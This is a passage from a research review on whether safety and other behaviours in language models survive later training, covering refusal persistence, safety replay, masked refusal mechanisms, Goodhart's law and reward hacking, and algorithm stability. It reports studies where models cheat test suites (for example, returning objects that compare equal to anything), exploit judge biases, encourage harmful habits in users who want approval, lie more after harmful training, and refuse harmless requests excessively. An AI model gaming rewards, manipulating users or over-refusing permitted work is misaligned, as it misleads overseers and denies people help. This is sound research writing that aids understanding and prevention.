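The researchers next trained both models with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both models' accuracy started near zero and, over three seeds, rose to 59.4% for the web-text model and 58.7% for the safety-text model. But the web-text model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 percentage points, while the safety-text model's fell by only 6.1. A second arithmetic task showed the same pattern.

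Equal accuracy makes it unlikely that the safety-text model kept its refusals by learning less, though it doesn't prove that both policies changed by the same amount. After a different kind of later training, the safety-text model also refused harmless requests more often, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The model had kept a general tendency to refuse, which is less useful than judging requests correctly.

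In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make safety last by teaching it alongside general reasoning, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. For each of a large set of harmful and ordinary prompts, the model wrote a document describing the user's goal, relevant knowledge, possible consequences and the best response. It then wrote its reasoning and an answer. Another model filtered the results, and the original model trained on about 200 million tokens of them. For Qwen3-4B, this reduced the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 34.1% to 6.6%.

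Zhao and colleagues then ran GRPO on 5,000 prompts, either all general or half safety and half general. When both runs started from the ordinary Qwen3-4B, the general-only run ended 13.2 points less safe than the mixed run. The gap was 1.4 points when both started from the mid-trained model.

These figures compare the ends of two runs, so they don't measure how much safety GRPO removed. The ordinary model had received no safety training, so some of its 13.2-point gap may come from safety it learned in the mixed run and never had in the other. The small gap for the mid-trained model is still good evidence that its safety depended little on continued safety rewards.

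### Agents trained to be helpful

For an agent that uses tools, safety often means checking before it acts. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) studied this with 144 simulated tasks. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medicine without giving the amount. A safe agent asks for the dose, but one tested model guessed it and changed the prescription.

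Plaut trained four language models for safety and then for helpfulness, using direct preference optimization (DPO). This method learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the better answer in each pair more likely. The training used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. Plaut measured how much safety remained as

persistence = [*S*(safety, then helpfulness) − *S*(helpfulness only)] / [*S*(safety only) − *S*(helpfulness only)]

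where *S* is the average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 3. If the three kinds of training gave scores of 2.3, 1.5 and 2.5, in the order of the formula's terms *S*(safety, then helpfulness), *S*(helpfulness only) and *S*(safety only), persistence would be 80%. The actual average was 84%, with a range from 64% to 105% across models and settings. In the reverse order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training.

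Safe behaviour may have survived partly because it still earned a good helpfulness score. An agent that offered the user clear options without acting typically scored 2 out of 3, while one that refused outright scored 0. The later training therefore discouraged refusal but did little to discourage asking.

The helpfulness training may also have been too weak. It raised helpfulness only slightly in the safety-trained models, and Plaut could not rule out that it was ineffective in general. Lu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is a stronger test in this respect, because both models clearly learned the new task.

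### Alignment training before capability training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used a larger model and a pipeline close to the company's own. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) describing AI systems that choose the right action, and another on the same number of documents about AI systems that misbehave. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

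On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the versions ranked as expected, and the version trained on good examples kept its score or dropped slightly during reinforcement learning. The differences mostly disappeared on tests less similar to the documents. The two sets of documents led to similar results on five of seven chat tests, and on one of the other two, the version trained on misbehaviour did better. In tests with tools, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

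The stories may never have affected how the model behaved in realistic tasks, so reinforcement learning may not have erased anything. Neutral training also didn't always reduce safety. During reinforcement learning, scores improved on every chat test except one about blackmail, even though the reward covered only mathematics, code and reasoning.

In a later OpenAI experiment, reported in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits such as honesty, and the resulting model resisted harmful prompts and harmful fine-tuning better. Resisting deliberate pressure may differ from persisting under neutral training.

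### Why do the results conflict?

How a model learns safe behaviour affects how well it retains that behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues used a set of reasoning examples as ordinary fine-tuning data for Qwen3-4B, the rate of harmful answers was 22.8%, no better than with standard fine-tuning. Using the same examples as mid-training data reduced the rate to 7.5%.

The content of the safety data also matters. OpenAI's documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), and Zhao and colleagues compared documents from the same project with their own. When the later fine-tuning included safety examples, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to 4.6% of harmful prompts with the project's documents and 3.4% with Zhao and colleagues' documents. With only general examples, the rates were 18.0% and 5.1%, so most of the difference appeared only when the fine-tuning had no safety examples.

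Anthropic's results also support teaching models the reasons for good behaviour. While Claude 4 was still training, the company assessed its alignment and found problems such as blackmail in fictional dilemmas. In later experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, reduced misbehaviour on one test of such dilemmas to about zero by training models to advise people facing ethical problems. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This comparison concerns behaviour in new situations rather than after further training, but it is relevant here because a later checkpoint can only keep what an earlier one has learned.

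*Alignment Pretraining* describes evidence that models tend to return to behaviour they learned in pretraining, an effect called *alignment elasticity*. This would favour teaching safety early. However, Lu and colleagues gave a model equal amounts of safety text and web text before fine-tuning and DPO, and found that the safety text protected refusal only when it came last. On one benchmark, refusal fell by 34.8 points when the safety text came last and by 50.7 points when the web text did.

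The protection also depended on how much other text the model had trained on before the safety text. It was 9.1 points when the safety text amounted to about 1% of earlier pretraining, but only about 0.5 points at 0.01%. A small amount of safety text may therefore do little after long pretraining, and OpenAI lists too little data as a possible reason for its own weak results.

How much a neutral task weakens safe behaviour depends on the task and its place in the training order. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on code, German summaries and science questions in every possible order. Before this training, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 5.8% of harmful requests. After training on science questions, the rate was 10.4% when they were the first task and averaged 47.7% when they were the last. Later training partly reversed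 some losses. In one order, Mistral-7B's rate rose from 52.1% to 72.9% over two tasks, then fell to 57.9% after training on code.

Safety also tends to fall as the policy moves further from its safety-trained version. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained five models for safety and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. The models' safety scores fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, and larger models lost less. At a divergence of about 0.3 per token, the models' helpfulness was also close to collapse. Safety may therefore appear to persist in a study with a low learning rate when more aggressive training would greatly reduce it.

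Refusing a harmful message and acting safely with tools are different abilities, so a chat test showing that refusal has survived can't show whether an agent still checks a dose before changing it. Plaut tested 19 open-weight models before training four of them. All 19 scored poorly on safety, even though the four had already received safety training from their developers. Most of the 19 acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for missing information.

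### Preparing a policy for later training

Sabbaghi and colleagues also developed a way to make safety more durable before the later training begins. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), modifies GRPO. Where GRPO maximises the current policy's average reward, FRPO maximises the lowest average reward of any policy *Q* that later training might reach:

max over π of min over *Q* of E_*Q*[*r*], with KL(*Q* ‖ π) ≤ ρ

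Here *r* is the reward for an answer and ρ is the assumed limit on later change. As in GRPO, a separate penalty keeps π close to its starting model.

Checking every possible *Q* would be impossible, but the worst one has a known form. It multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(−*r*/λ), which makes low-reward answers more likely. For a fixed λ, the objective then becomes

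−λ log E_π[e^(−*r*/λ)]

which the algorithm can estimate from the current policy's own answers. A smaller λ protects against larger changes, and a very large λ gives ordinary GRPO.

Suppose a steady policy always earns 0.8 on harmful requests, while an erratic one earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the other 10%. The erratic policy scores higher under GRPO because its average reward is 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the FRPO objective is 0.8 for the steady policy and 0.45 for the erratic one. The worst change that FRPO accounts for at this λ would raise the erratic policy's share of bad answers from 10% to 94%, but the steady policy would still earn 0.8 because it has no bad answers to make more common.

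In the experiments, FRPO and GRPO initially produced similarly safe models, but the FRPO models refused harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics. The extra safety did not come from learning less, since a Mistral model first trained with FRPO scored 56.2% on the mathematics task, against 55.5% with GRPO. When the later stage was reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the FRPO models again kept more of their safety but ended up slightly less helpful than the GRPO models.

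FRPO can also protect ordinary skills. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and with FRPO, reaching 73.0% on a benchmark, and then fine-tuned it on programming. Mathematics accuracy fell to 42.3% for the GRPO model and to 64.5% for the best FRPO model, while programming scores were almost identical. All seven values of λ gave a higher average than GRPO, although the largest barely did.

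The worst-case guarantee is weaker in practice than the formula suggests. The theory limits the divergence between whole answers, but the researchers chose λ using the divergence per token. A divergence of 0.1 per token adds up to 20 over an answer of 200 tokens, so a fine-tuned model can be far outside the range the guarantee covers.

### Replaying safety data

A developer who controls the later training can mix safety examples into it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 training examples. Of the safety examples, 350 paired harmful prompts with refusals, and 150 paired harmless but suspicious-looking prompts with helpful answers.

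They compared two ways of using the examples. *Supervised replay* trains the model to give the stored answers, while *distillation* trains it to reproduce the original model's outputs on the same text. The combined loss is

*L* = *L*_task + β *L*_answers + α *L*_outputs

where *L*_answers is the error in predicting the stored answers and *L*_outputs is the squared difference from the original model's raw scores for each possible next token. Setting α or β to zero removes the corresponding part.

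The table gives averages over three task orders. The harmless requests are difficult cases that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
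| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Without replay, Llama refused far fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, so the training had weakened refusal in general. Distillation largely preserved the original behaviour, including Mistral's tendency to answer harmful requests and Llama's tendency to refuse harmless ones. Supervised replay made Mistral much safer than it was at the start, but the model then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Scores on the three new tasks were similar with and without replay, so they would not have revealed this excessive refusal.

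Changing the mixture to equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples helped somewhat. In the two task orders tested, Mistral refused harmless requests 11 to 15 percentage points less often, but gave harmful answers 1 to 6 points more often.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, developers can replay safety prompts and reward safe answers to them, as in Zhao and colleagues' mixed GRPO run.

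### Is the behaviour erased or masked?

A model that stops refusing may still contain the mechanism that produced its refusals. The behaviour is *masked* if another learned response overrides that mechanism, and *erased* if the mechanism is gone. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, but masked behaviour should be easier to restore.

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, looked for safe behaviour that training on long worked solutions had masked in language models. They first added safety reminders or examples to the prompts. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this lowered the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 33% to between 17% and 27%, depending on the method, but also lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 88% to between 75% and 81%.

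This trade-off suggested that reasoning was overriding safety. Li and colleagues therefore removed neurons that ranked in the top 40% by importance for reasoning problems but not in the top 30% for safety examples. Harmful answers became much less common, whereas removing a random 20% of neurons did not have this effect.

SafeReAct is a method for restoring a model's safety while preserving its ability to reason. It trains a few LoRA matrices so that the model's internal activity on harmful prompts resembles that of the version with neurons removed, while its activity on reasoning problems stays close to what it was before. After 300 training steps, harmful answers on the same benchmark fell from 23–45% to 1% or less in four reasoning models, and their accuracy in school mathematics fell by at most two points.

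The quick recovery fits with masking, but it could also mean that refusal is easy to teach. Li and colleagues say that three of the four models, those distilled from DeepSeek-R1, were not built on safety-trained models, so it is unclear what safe behaviour they had to recover. The fourth, OpenThinker-7B, is a better test because it came from a safety-trained Qwen model, and its rate fell from 43% to zero. Applying SafeReAct to a model that had never learned to refuse would help distinguish recovery from new learning. The researchers also chose the neurons using safety examples from one of the benchmarks used to measure recovery, and tuned the procedure on another.

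Even when refusal returns, it may work differently inside the network. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found a direction in Llama's internal activity that distinguished harmful from harmless requests. Removing each model's own version of this direction eliminated 69% of refusals in the original model and 71% after training with distillation, so the model still seemed to refuse in much the same way. After supervised replay, the model refused almost every harmful request in the test, but removing the direction eliminated only 6% of refusals.

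## What happens when the reward favours breaking the behaviour?

Training tends to remove a desired behaviour when the reward favours breaking it, but often not immediately. The behaviour may even improve at first, because the easiest ways to earn reward early in a run also serve the intended goal.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models with GRPO to solve programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite, which a program could also pass by cheating, for example by returning an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete suite, not used in training, measured whether the programs worked. The pass rate on the training tests rose to 86%, but on the complete suite it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. At first the model earned its reward mostly with correct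 programs. Later, more of its programs passed the training tests but only part of the complete suite, and finally it mostly cheated.

The incomplete suite is a *proxy reward*, a measurable substitute for the intended goal, and the complete suite measures the *true reward*. *Over-optimisation* means the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising, and *reward hacking* means a policy exploits a flaw in the proxy.

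The same thing can happen when a language model marks the answers. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a cheap judge to score answers to medical questions against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much marked answers to a separate set of questions. The score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the cheap judge's score for the same answers rose to 72%. In a run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

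A judge that always overscored by the same amount could not produce such a divergence, although the stronger judge's own errors may have changed as the policy changed. Yang and colleagues suggest that fixed criteria encourage shortcuts. For example, a model can satisfy "well-organized" by opening every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content. Dropping a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the fall in science from 21.5 to 16.4 points.

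### Why the proxy and the goal part ways

*Goodhart's law* is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain it geometrically. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state:

η(*s*, *a*) = Σ γ*ᵗ* P(*s*ₜ = *s*, *a*ₜ = *a*)

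The policy's return is the sum of η(*s*, *a*)*R*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions, so it is linear in these frequencies. The possible frequencies form a shape with flat sides, partly because none can be negative. If training always raises the proxy as fast as possible, the frequencies move in a straight line until they reach a side, then continue along it.

Suppose the delivery robot divides its working hours between waiting, delivering round the carpet and delivering across it. The proxy counts deliveries per hour, which gives 0, 3 and 4. The owner also cares about wear on the carpet, so the true values are 0, 3 and 1.

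| Stage | Waiting | Round the carpet | Across the carpet | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Waiting reaches zero | 0% | 43% | 57% | 3.57 | 1.86 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 |

At first the robot replaces waiting with both kinds of delivery, which raises both the proxy and the true value. Once it has no waiting time left, it can raise the proxy only by replacing trips around the carpet with trips across it. Each hour of trips it replaces adds 1 to the proxy and subtracts 2 from the true value.

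Reaching a side does not always make the true value fall. If an hour of crossing were really worth 3.5, the true value would keep rising to the end. Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of small artificial environments, rewards and settings, and the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often real training runs over-optimise.

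### When to stop

The owner can't see the true value, but may know roughly how far the proxy could be from it. Karwowski and colleagues measure this distance as an angle θ between the two rewards, ignoring differences that cannot affect how they rank policies. At an angle of zero, both rewards rank all policies identically. If θ is an upper bound on the angle, their rule stops training at the first policy π*ᵢ* for which

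[*J*(π*ᵢ*₊₁) − *J*(π*ᵢ*)] / ‖η*ᵢ*₊₁ − η*ᵢ*‖ < sin(θ)‖*R̃*‖

Here *J* is the proxy return and *R̃* is the proxy reward without the parts that cannot affect the ranking of policies. The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour. When this gain is too small, further training would lower at least one possible true reward within the angle θ.

The angle in the robot's case is about 55°, so the threshold is about 2.4. The gain is 2.94 while the robot is giving up waiting and drops to 0.71 once it never waits. The rule therefore stops training at that point, which has the highest true value on the path. If the owner wrongly assumed an angle of at most 10°, the threshold would be about 0.5 and training would continue until the robot always crossed the carpet.

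Overestimating the angle is safe but can cut off useful training. The rule prevented every fall in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It is the best rule for the worst case only if the gain per unit of change shrinks steadily during training. Otherwise, it may stop training too early, but it still avoids a fall.

Commenting on a blog post about *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that proxies usually fail by breaking down completely in new situations, not by being slightly wrong everywhere. For instance, a reward for dead snakes reduces the number of snakes until people start farming them. One of the paper's authors replied that the angle used to compare two rewards gives equal weight to all states and actions, including those that current policies rarely reach. Two rewards that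 agree on everything the policy does now can therefore still have a large angle between them. This answers the objection in theory, but applying it would require knowing how well the proxy works in situations that no policy has reached yet.

Another commenter doubted that training language models with reinforcement learning resembles steepest ascent through occupancy measures. The geometry shows how the true return can peak and then fall, but it doesn't show that this caused the declines in the programming and medical experiments.

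### Not every curve rises and then falls

A flawed proxy does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), true quality levelled off instead of falling, although 41% to 66% of the gain in the proxy had no matching gain in quality.

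True performance can also fall from the earliest measured checkpoints. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model trained with GRPO on legal questions got 50% of 84 test questions right at step 15 and 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. On a set of 320 questions, training changed 141 answers from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. A developer who expected an initial improvement would have kept training a model that was already getting worse.

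The quality of the proxy affects how soon a decline begins. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that a proxy trained only on an expert model's numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 steps, even after each update to the proxy. A proxy also trained on the expert's written feedback was more robust.

### Training against a constitution

Earlier training can slow the loss of a behaviour that the reward opposes. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a written statement of how it should behave. The rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The original model did not have the last two preferences, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked.

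The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten in a particular form. After 60 steps, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of rewritten test requests, compared with 82% for gpt-oss-20b without the constitution. By step 120, the rates were about the same. Testing only at step 60 would have suggested that the protection lasted.

Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65% by step 120. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm took about as long to change, so learning that rule was not specifically responsible for the delay. Reminding the models of their constitution afterwards did not bring the rate close to its original level.

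In a second experiment, the reward came from programming tasks that the model could pass by cheating. The constitution-trained models learned to cheat on similar tasks, but on short, mostly non-programming tasks they cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same training. After the training on harmful requests, gpt-oss-20b lied more often than before on a separate test, while the constitution-trained models' rate of lying barely rose.

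The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often weakened, even when the later reward didn't oppose the constitution. That loss resembles the side effects of neutral training. Khursheed and colleagues used only one model and trained it once on each constitution. Their reward was also unusually direct, since half of each batch were rewritten requests.

### Do beneficial traits resist harmful training?

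Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for traits such as honesty in 5% of its reinforcement-learning data. They then fine-tuned both this model and one that had not gone through reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. In the rewarded model, behaviours that this harmful training did not directly target also survived better than those it did.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall with beneficial-trait training |
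|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The two health tests measure what the fine-tuning targeted, and the beneficial traits protected those scores only a little. On the other three tests, the model's average fall was 0.26 points smaller than the comparison model's. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the beneficial traits. A comparison with a model that had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning would separate the two explanations.

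### The same reward, different outcomes

Even when a reward openly favours harmful behaviour, the behaviour can appear at very different times in runs with different seeds. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine such behaviour to one context. They trained a model on documents saying that AI systems may misbehave when a special marker is present. They then used GRPO to reward dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice with the marker in the prompt, and tested the model without the marker.

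The averaged curves rose gradually, but the individual runs began to misbehave at very different times. If three seeds jump from 0% to 90% harmful answers at steps 50, 100 and 150, their average climbs through 30% and 60%, although no run ever has either rate. With documents covering several kinds of misbehaviour, every seed gave almost no harmful advice when the marker was absent. With each narrower set of documents about misbehaviour, the harmful advice spread beyond the marked context in at least one seed. A related experiment rewarded instruction-following alongside dangerous advice, and instruction-following improved steadily in every run, so an average described it well.

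Error bars based on pooled test scores can hide such differences too, as *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) points out.

Models that behave alike at the start of training can also behave very differently by the end. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models to please simulated users. In one environment, the model acted as a therapy chatbot for users tempted by harmful habits. Half of the users wanted encouragement, and the researchers measured how much more the model encouraged those users than the others. This difference started at zero for Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The two larger models stayed relatively safe. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference did not increase for the first half of the run, then rose sharply and passed that of models with fewer parameters.

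Larger size alone did not keep models from becoming harmful. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. In the other two environments, larger models exploited users more, partly because they were better at detecting from a message's style that its writer wanted approval.

### Instability, or training working as specified?

In many of these cases, training did what the reward specified. The proxy kept rising as the behaviour disappeared, and the robot in the example ends up crossing the carpet even with exact values and no randomness. Calling this instability would suggest the wrong remedy, such as smaller updates. Those might delay the loss of the behaviour, but the robot would still earn more reward by crossing. The owner would have to change the reward or stop training.

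But the reward doesn't fully determine what a model learns. In the therapy environment, models could also earn high rewards safely, for example by asking the user questions. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the reward favoured dangerous advice when the marker was present but didn't specify how the model should behave without it. Chance therefore had the most influence where the reward allowed several outcomes. It also affected when the rewarded behaviour appeared, so two runs with the same reward could end differently if both stopped after the same number of steps.

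The reward plausibly explains the direction of change, and randomness the differences between runs. If the proxy reward rises when the behaviour disappears, and the policy eventually loses the behaviour under every seed, the reward is probably the main cause. If the policy loses it under only some seeds, the policies may have learned different ways to earn the same reward, or the remaining runs may need more time. Longer runs would help distinguish these possibilities.

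### What early checkpoints can predict

Good behaviour at an early checkpoint is weak evidence of good behaviour later. Eshuijs and colleagues sampled 100 answers from each initial model, and the results were a poor predictor of which models would become harmful. One possible reason is that the harmful behaviour was too rare to show up in a small sample. If a harmful strategy appears in one answer in 1,000, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing it. One of their training runs generated 3,000 answers, which gives a 95% chance of producing the strategy at least once, and GRPO can then reinforce it.

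Existing safety tests did little better. The researchers found that only one of seven benchmarks was a useful predictor. It measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, and was useful only when the exploit involved guessing what the user wanted to hear.

A checkpoint that behaves well may already have learned what it needs to misbehave, and questions about the reward can reveal this when ordinary behaviour does not. Beigi and colleagues showed each checkpoint a fixed set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might exploit a gap in the tests. Checkpoints that answered well tended to cheat more later, even if they rarely cheated at the time. When the researchers switched to the true reward, cheating became rare, but the models could still identify the flaws and quickly resumed cheating once the proxy reward was restored.

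A model's internal activity may also reveal emerging misalignment before behavioural tests detect it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers. With only 5% bad answers, a feature of the network linked to morally questionable characters became more active, although the model showed no misalignment in a behavioural test. Larger shares of bad answers produced misalignment. The experiment compared separately trained models, so it doesn't show how early the feature would become more active within one run.

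Predicting when a run will go wrong is harder, partly because the timing depends on the flaw in the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models exploited a judge's bias toward certain words or a certain tone early in training, but took longer to exploit its bias toward self-praise.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which a model cheats in at least half of its answers. Across 325 runs on programming problems, a higher initial rate of cheating did not always mean an earlier onset, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed. The paper therefore predicts a range of onset times. Its simulator tracks the probability that the model answers each problem correctly, cheats or does neither. It draws random answers from these probabilities and updates the probabilities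 using patterns learned from earlier runs.

Trained on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted the median onset for eight set-ups of a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up had an error of 23.5%, because onset varied so much between runs. Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose the order of training problems, which nearly doubled the time before cheating became dominant. The simulator needs earlier runs on the same problems and a way to detect the cheating, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has yet seen.

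## Which algorithms are more prone to losing behaviour, and why?

No algorithm is the most stable in every direct comparison. On simulated robots, SAC tends to train more steadily than TD3, and PPO can be more vulnerable to a sudden disturbance than either. In language models, reinforcement learning usually damages old skills less than supervised fine-tuning does, though careful tuning can remove much of the difference.

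### Similar returns, different reliability

The robot experiments by Chan and colleagues covered REINFORCE, PPO, TD3, SAC and DDPG (the predecessor of TD3). SAC and TD3 had the highest median returns, which were about equal, but SAC ranked ahead of TD3 on all five measures of reliability during training.

SAC's entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the actor's choices, may explain its advantage, but the two algorithms differ in other ways. Training SAC with and without the bonus would be a better test of this explanation.

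An algorithm that trains more steadily can still produce an inconsistent final policy. When Chan and colleagues ran each final policy repeatedly, SAC and TD3 ranked relatively poorly for consistency between episodes, despite their high returns.

In the Atari experiments, Rainbow had a higher median score than IQN, a DQN variant that predicts a distribution of returns instead of their average. But IQN ranked higher on many of the reliability measures, although not all of these differences were statistically significant.

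### Recovering from a sudden disturbance

An algorithm that is stable in ordinary training may still fail after a disturbance. In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) briefly raised the learning rate while PPO, SAC and TD3 were training on HalfCheetah. The three algorithms had similar returns beforehand, but PPO collapsed and did not recover, while SAC and TD3 kept learning.

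Zhang and colleagues argue that controlled randomness protects training. The entropy bonus can't be the whole explanation, because TD3 has none and also survived. Replay may also protect training, because after a bad update SAC and TD3 still have data from before the shock, whereas PPO learns only from what the damaged policy does.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, explain why data from the current policy may be insufficient for recovery. An ordinary policy-gradient update has the form

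Σ *d*(*s*) Σ *Q*(*s*, *a*)∇π(*a*|*s*)

where *d*(*s*) is how often the current policy visits state *s*. A state that the policy has stopped visiting therefore has almost no weight. For policies stored in a table and exact values, the researchers prove that training reaches the optimum in general only if the total update weight of every state, summed over training, is infinite.

Suppose the delivery robot spends 10% of its time in a corridor, and this share halves after every update. With a step size of 1, the corridor's total weight never exceeds 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, however long training lasts. Updates on stored or exploratory data can keep adding to this total. Laroche and Tachet des Combes trained one policy to earn reward and another to explore, with a separate buffer for each. In small test problems, this agent escaped poor policies better than the actor-critic methods they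 compared it with.

Replay is only a plausible explanation for the HalfCheetah result. Emptying SAC's buffer at the moment of the shock would test it. The same rise in learning rate may also have changed PPO's policy more than the others', because the algorithms make different numbers and kinds of updates.

### How far can the parameters move?

*Neuroevolution* improves a neural network by testing altered copies of it, without calculating a gradient through the network. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compared two such methods with PPO and several of its variants. *Evolution strategies* (ES) keep one network θ, test copies θ + σεᵢ with random changes εᵢ, and move θ in the direction Σ *F*ᵢεᵢ, where *F*ᵢ is the return of copy *i*. A *genetic algorithm* starts with a collection of networks, makes altered copies and keeps the best.

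ES scores a policy by the average return of slightly altered copies of it, so it favours parameters whose neighbours also perform well. If a robot policy earns 36 but half of its copies earn 36 and the other half earn nothing, the copies average 18. A policy that earns only 32, but whose copies all earn 32 too, therefore scores higher under ES.

Nisioti and colleagues measured this tolerance by shifting each layer's weights in a random direction, by a fraction of the layer's total weight norm. The *neighbourhood width* is the fraction at which half of the altered policies no longer solve the task. Across 13 settings with simple control tasks and gridworlds, the median width for ES was 3.9 times PPO's. Thresholds other than half gave ratios from 2.2 to 5.7. For the genetic algorithm, the ratio was between 1.6 and 2.8, but the difference from PPO was not statistically significant across settings.

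Training does not move parameters in random directions, so the researchers also tested changes in the direction of PPO's own updates and found that its neighbourhood was just as narrow. The risk of losing a behaviour depends on both the width of this neighbourhood and the size of the updates.

The researchers measured forgetting directly by switching tasks 19 times in each run. Each method's score was the return it achieved on each task when training on that task ended, minus the return it lost on old tasks. ES scored best in 8 of 18 settings, significantly ahead of every gradient-based method, and no gradient-based method had an equally clear lead in any setting. The genetic algorithm often learned new tasks better than ES but forgot more in every setting.

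An artificial example shows how a genetic algorithm can lose a property that the reward doesn't measure. Two tasks shared a flat region where every set of parameters earned the same score. Selection therefore didn't favour any point within the region, so the genetic algorithm drifted, and only 1 of 24 runs ended there. Evolution strategies (ES) had no gradient to follow and stayed in the region, provided the random changes it made to the parameters were too small to reach past the edge.

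ES also had weaknesses. PPO and its variants earned more reward than ES on HalfCheetah, even without task switches. When the researchers alternated between normal and reversed actions in two other tasks, ES learned only one version of each. With a million-parameter network on physics puzzles, ES's neighbourhood was no wider than PPO's.

The advantage may not extend to language models. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that ES came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO on new tasks but caused more forgetting. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) summarises the proposed explanation, which is that ES made larger changes, spread over more of the network's parameters.

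### Which policy-gradient methods collapse in language models?

In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on mathematics questions. They used the same hyperparameters for ten methods and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

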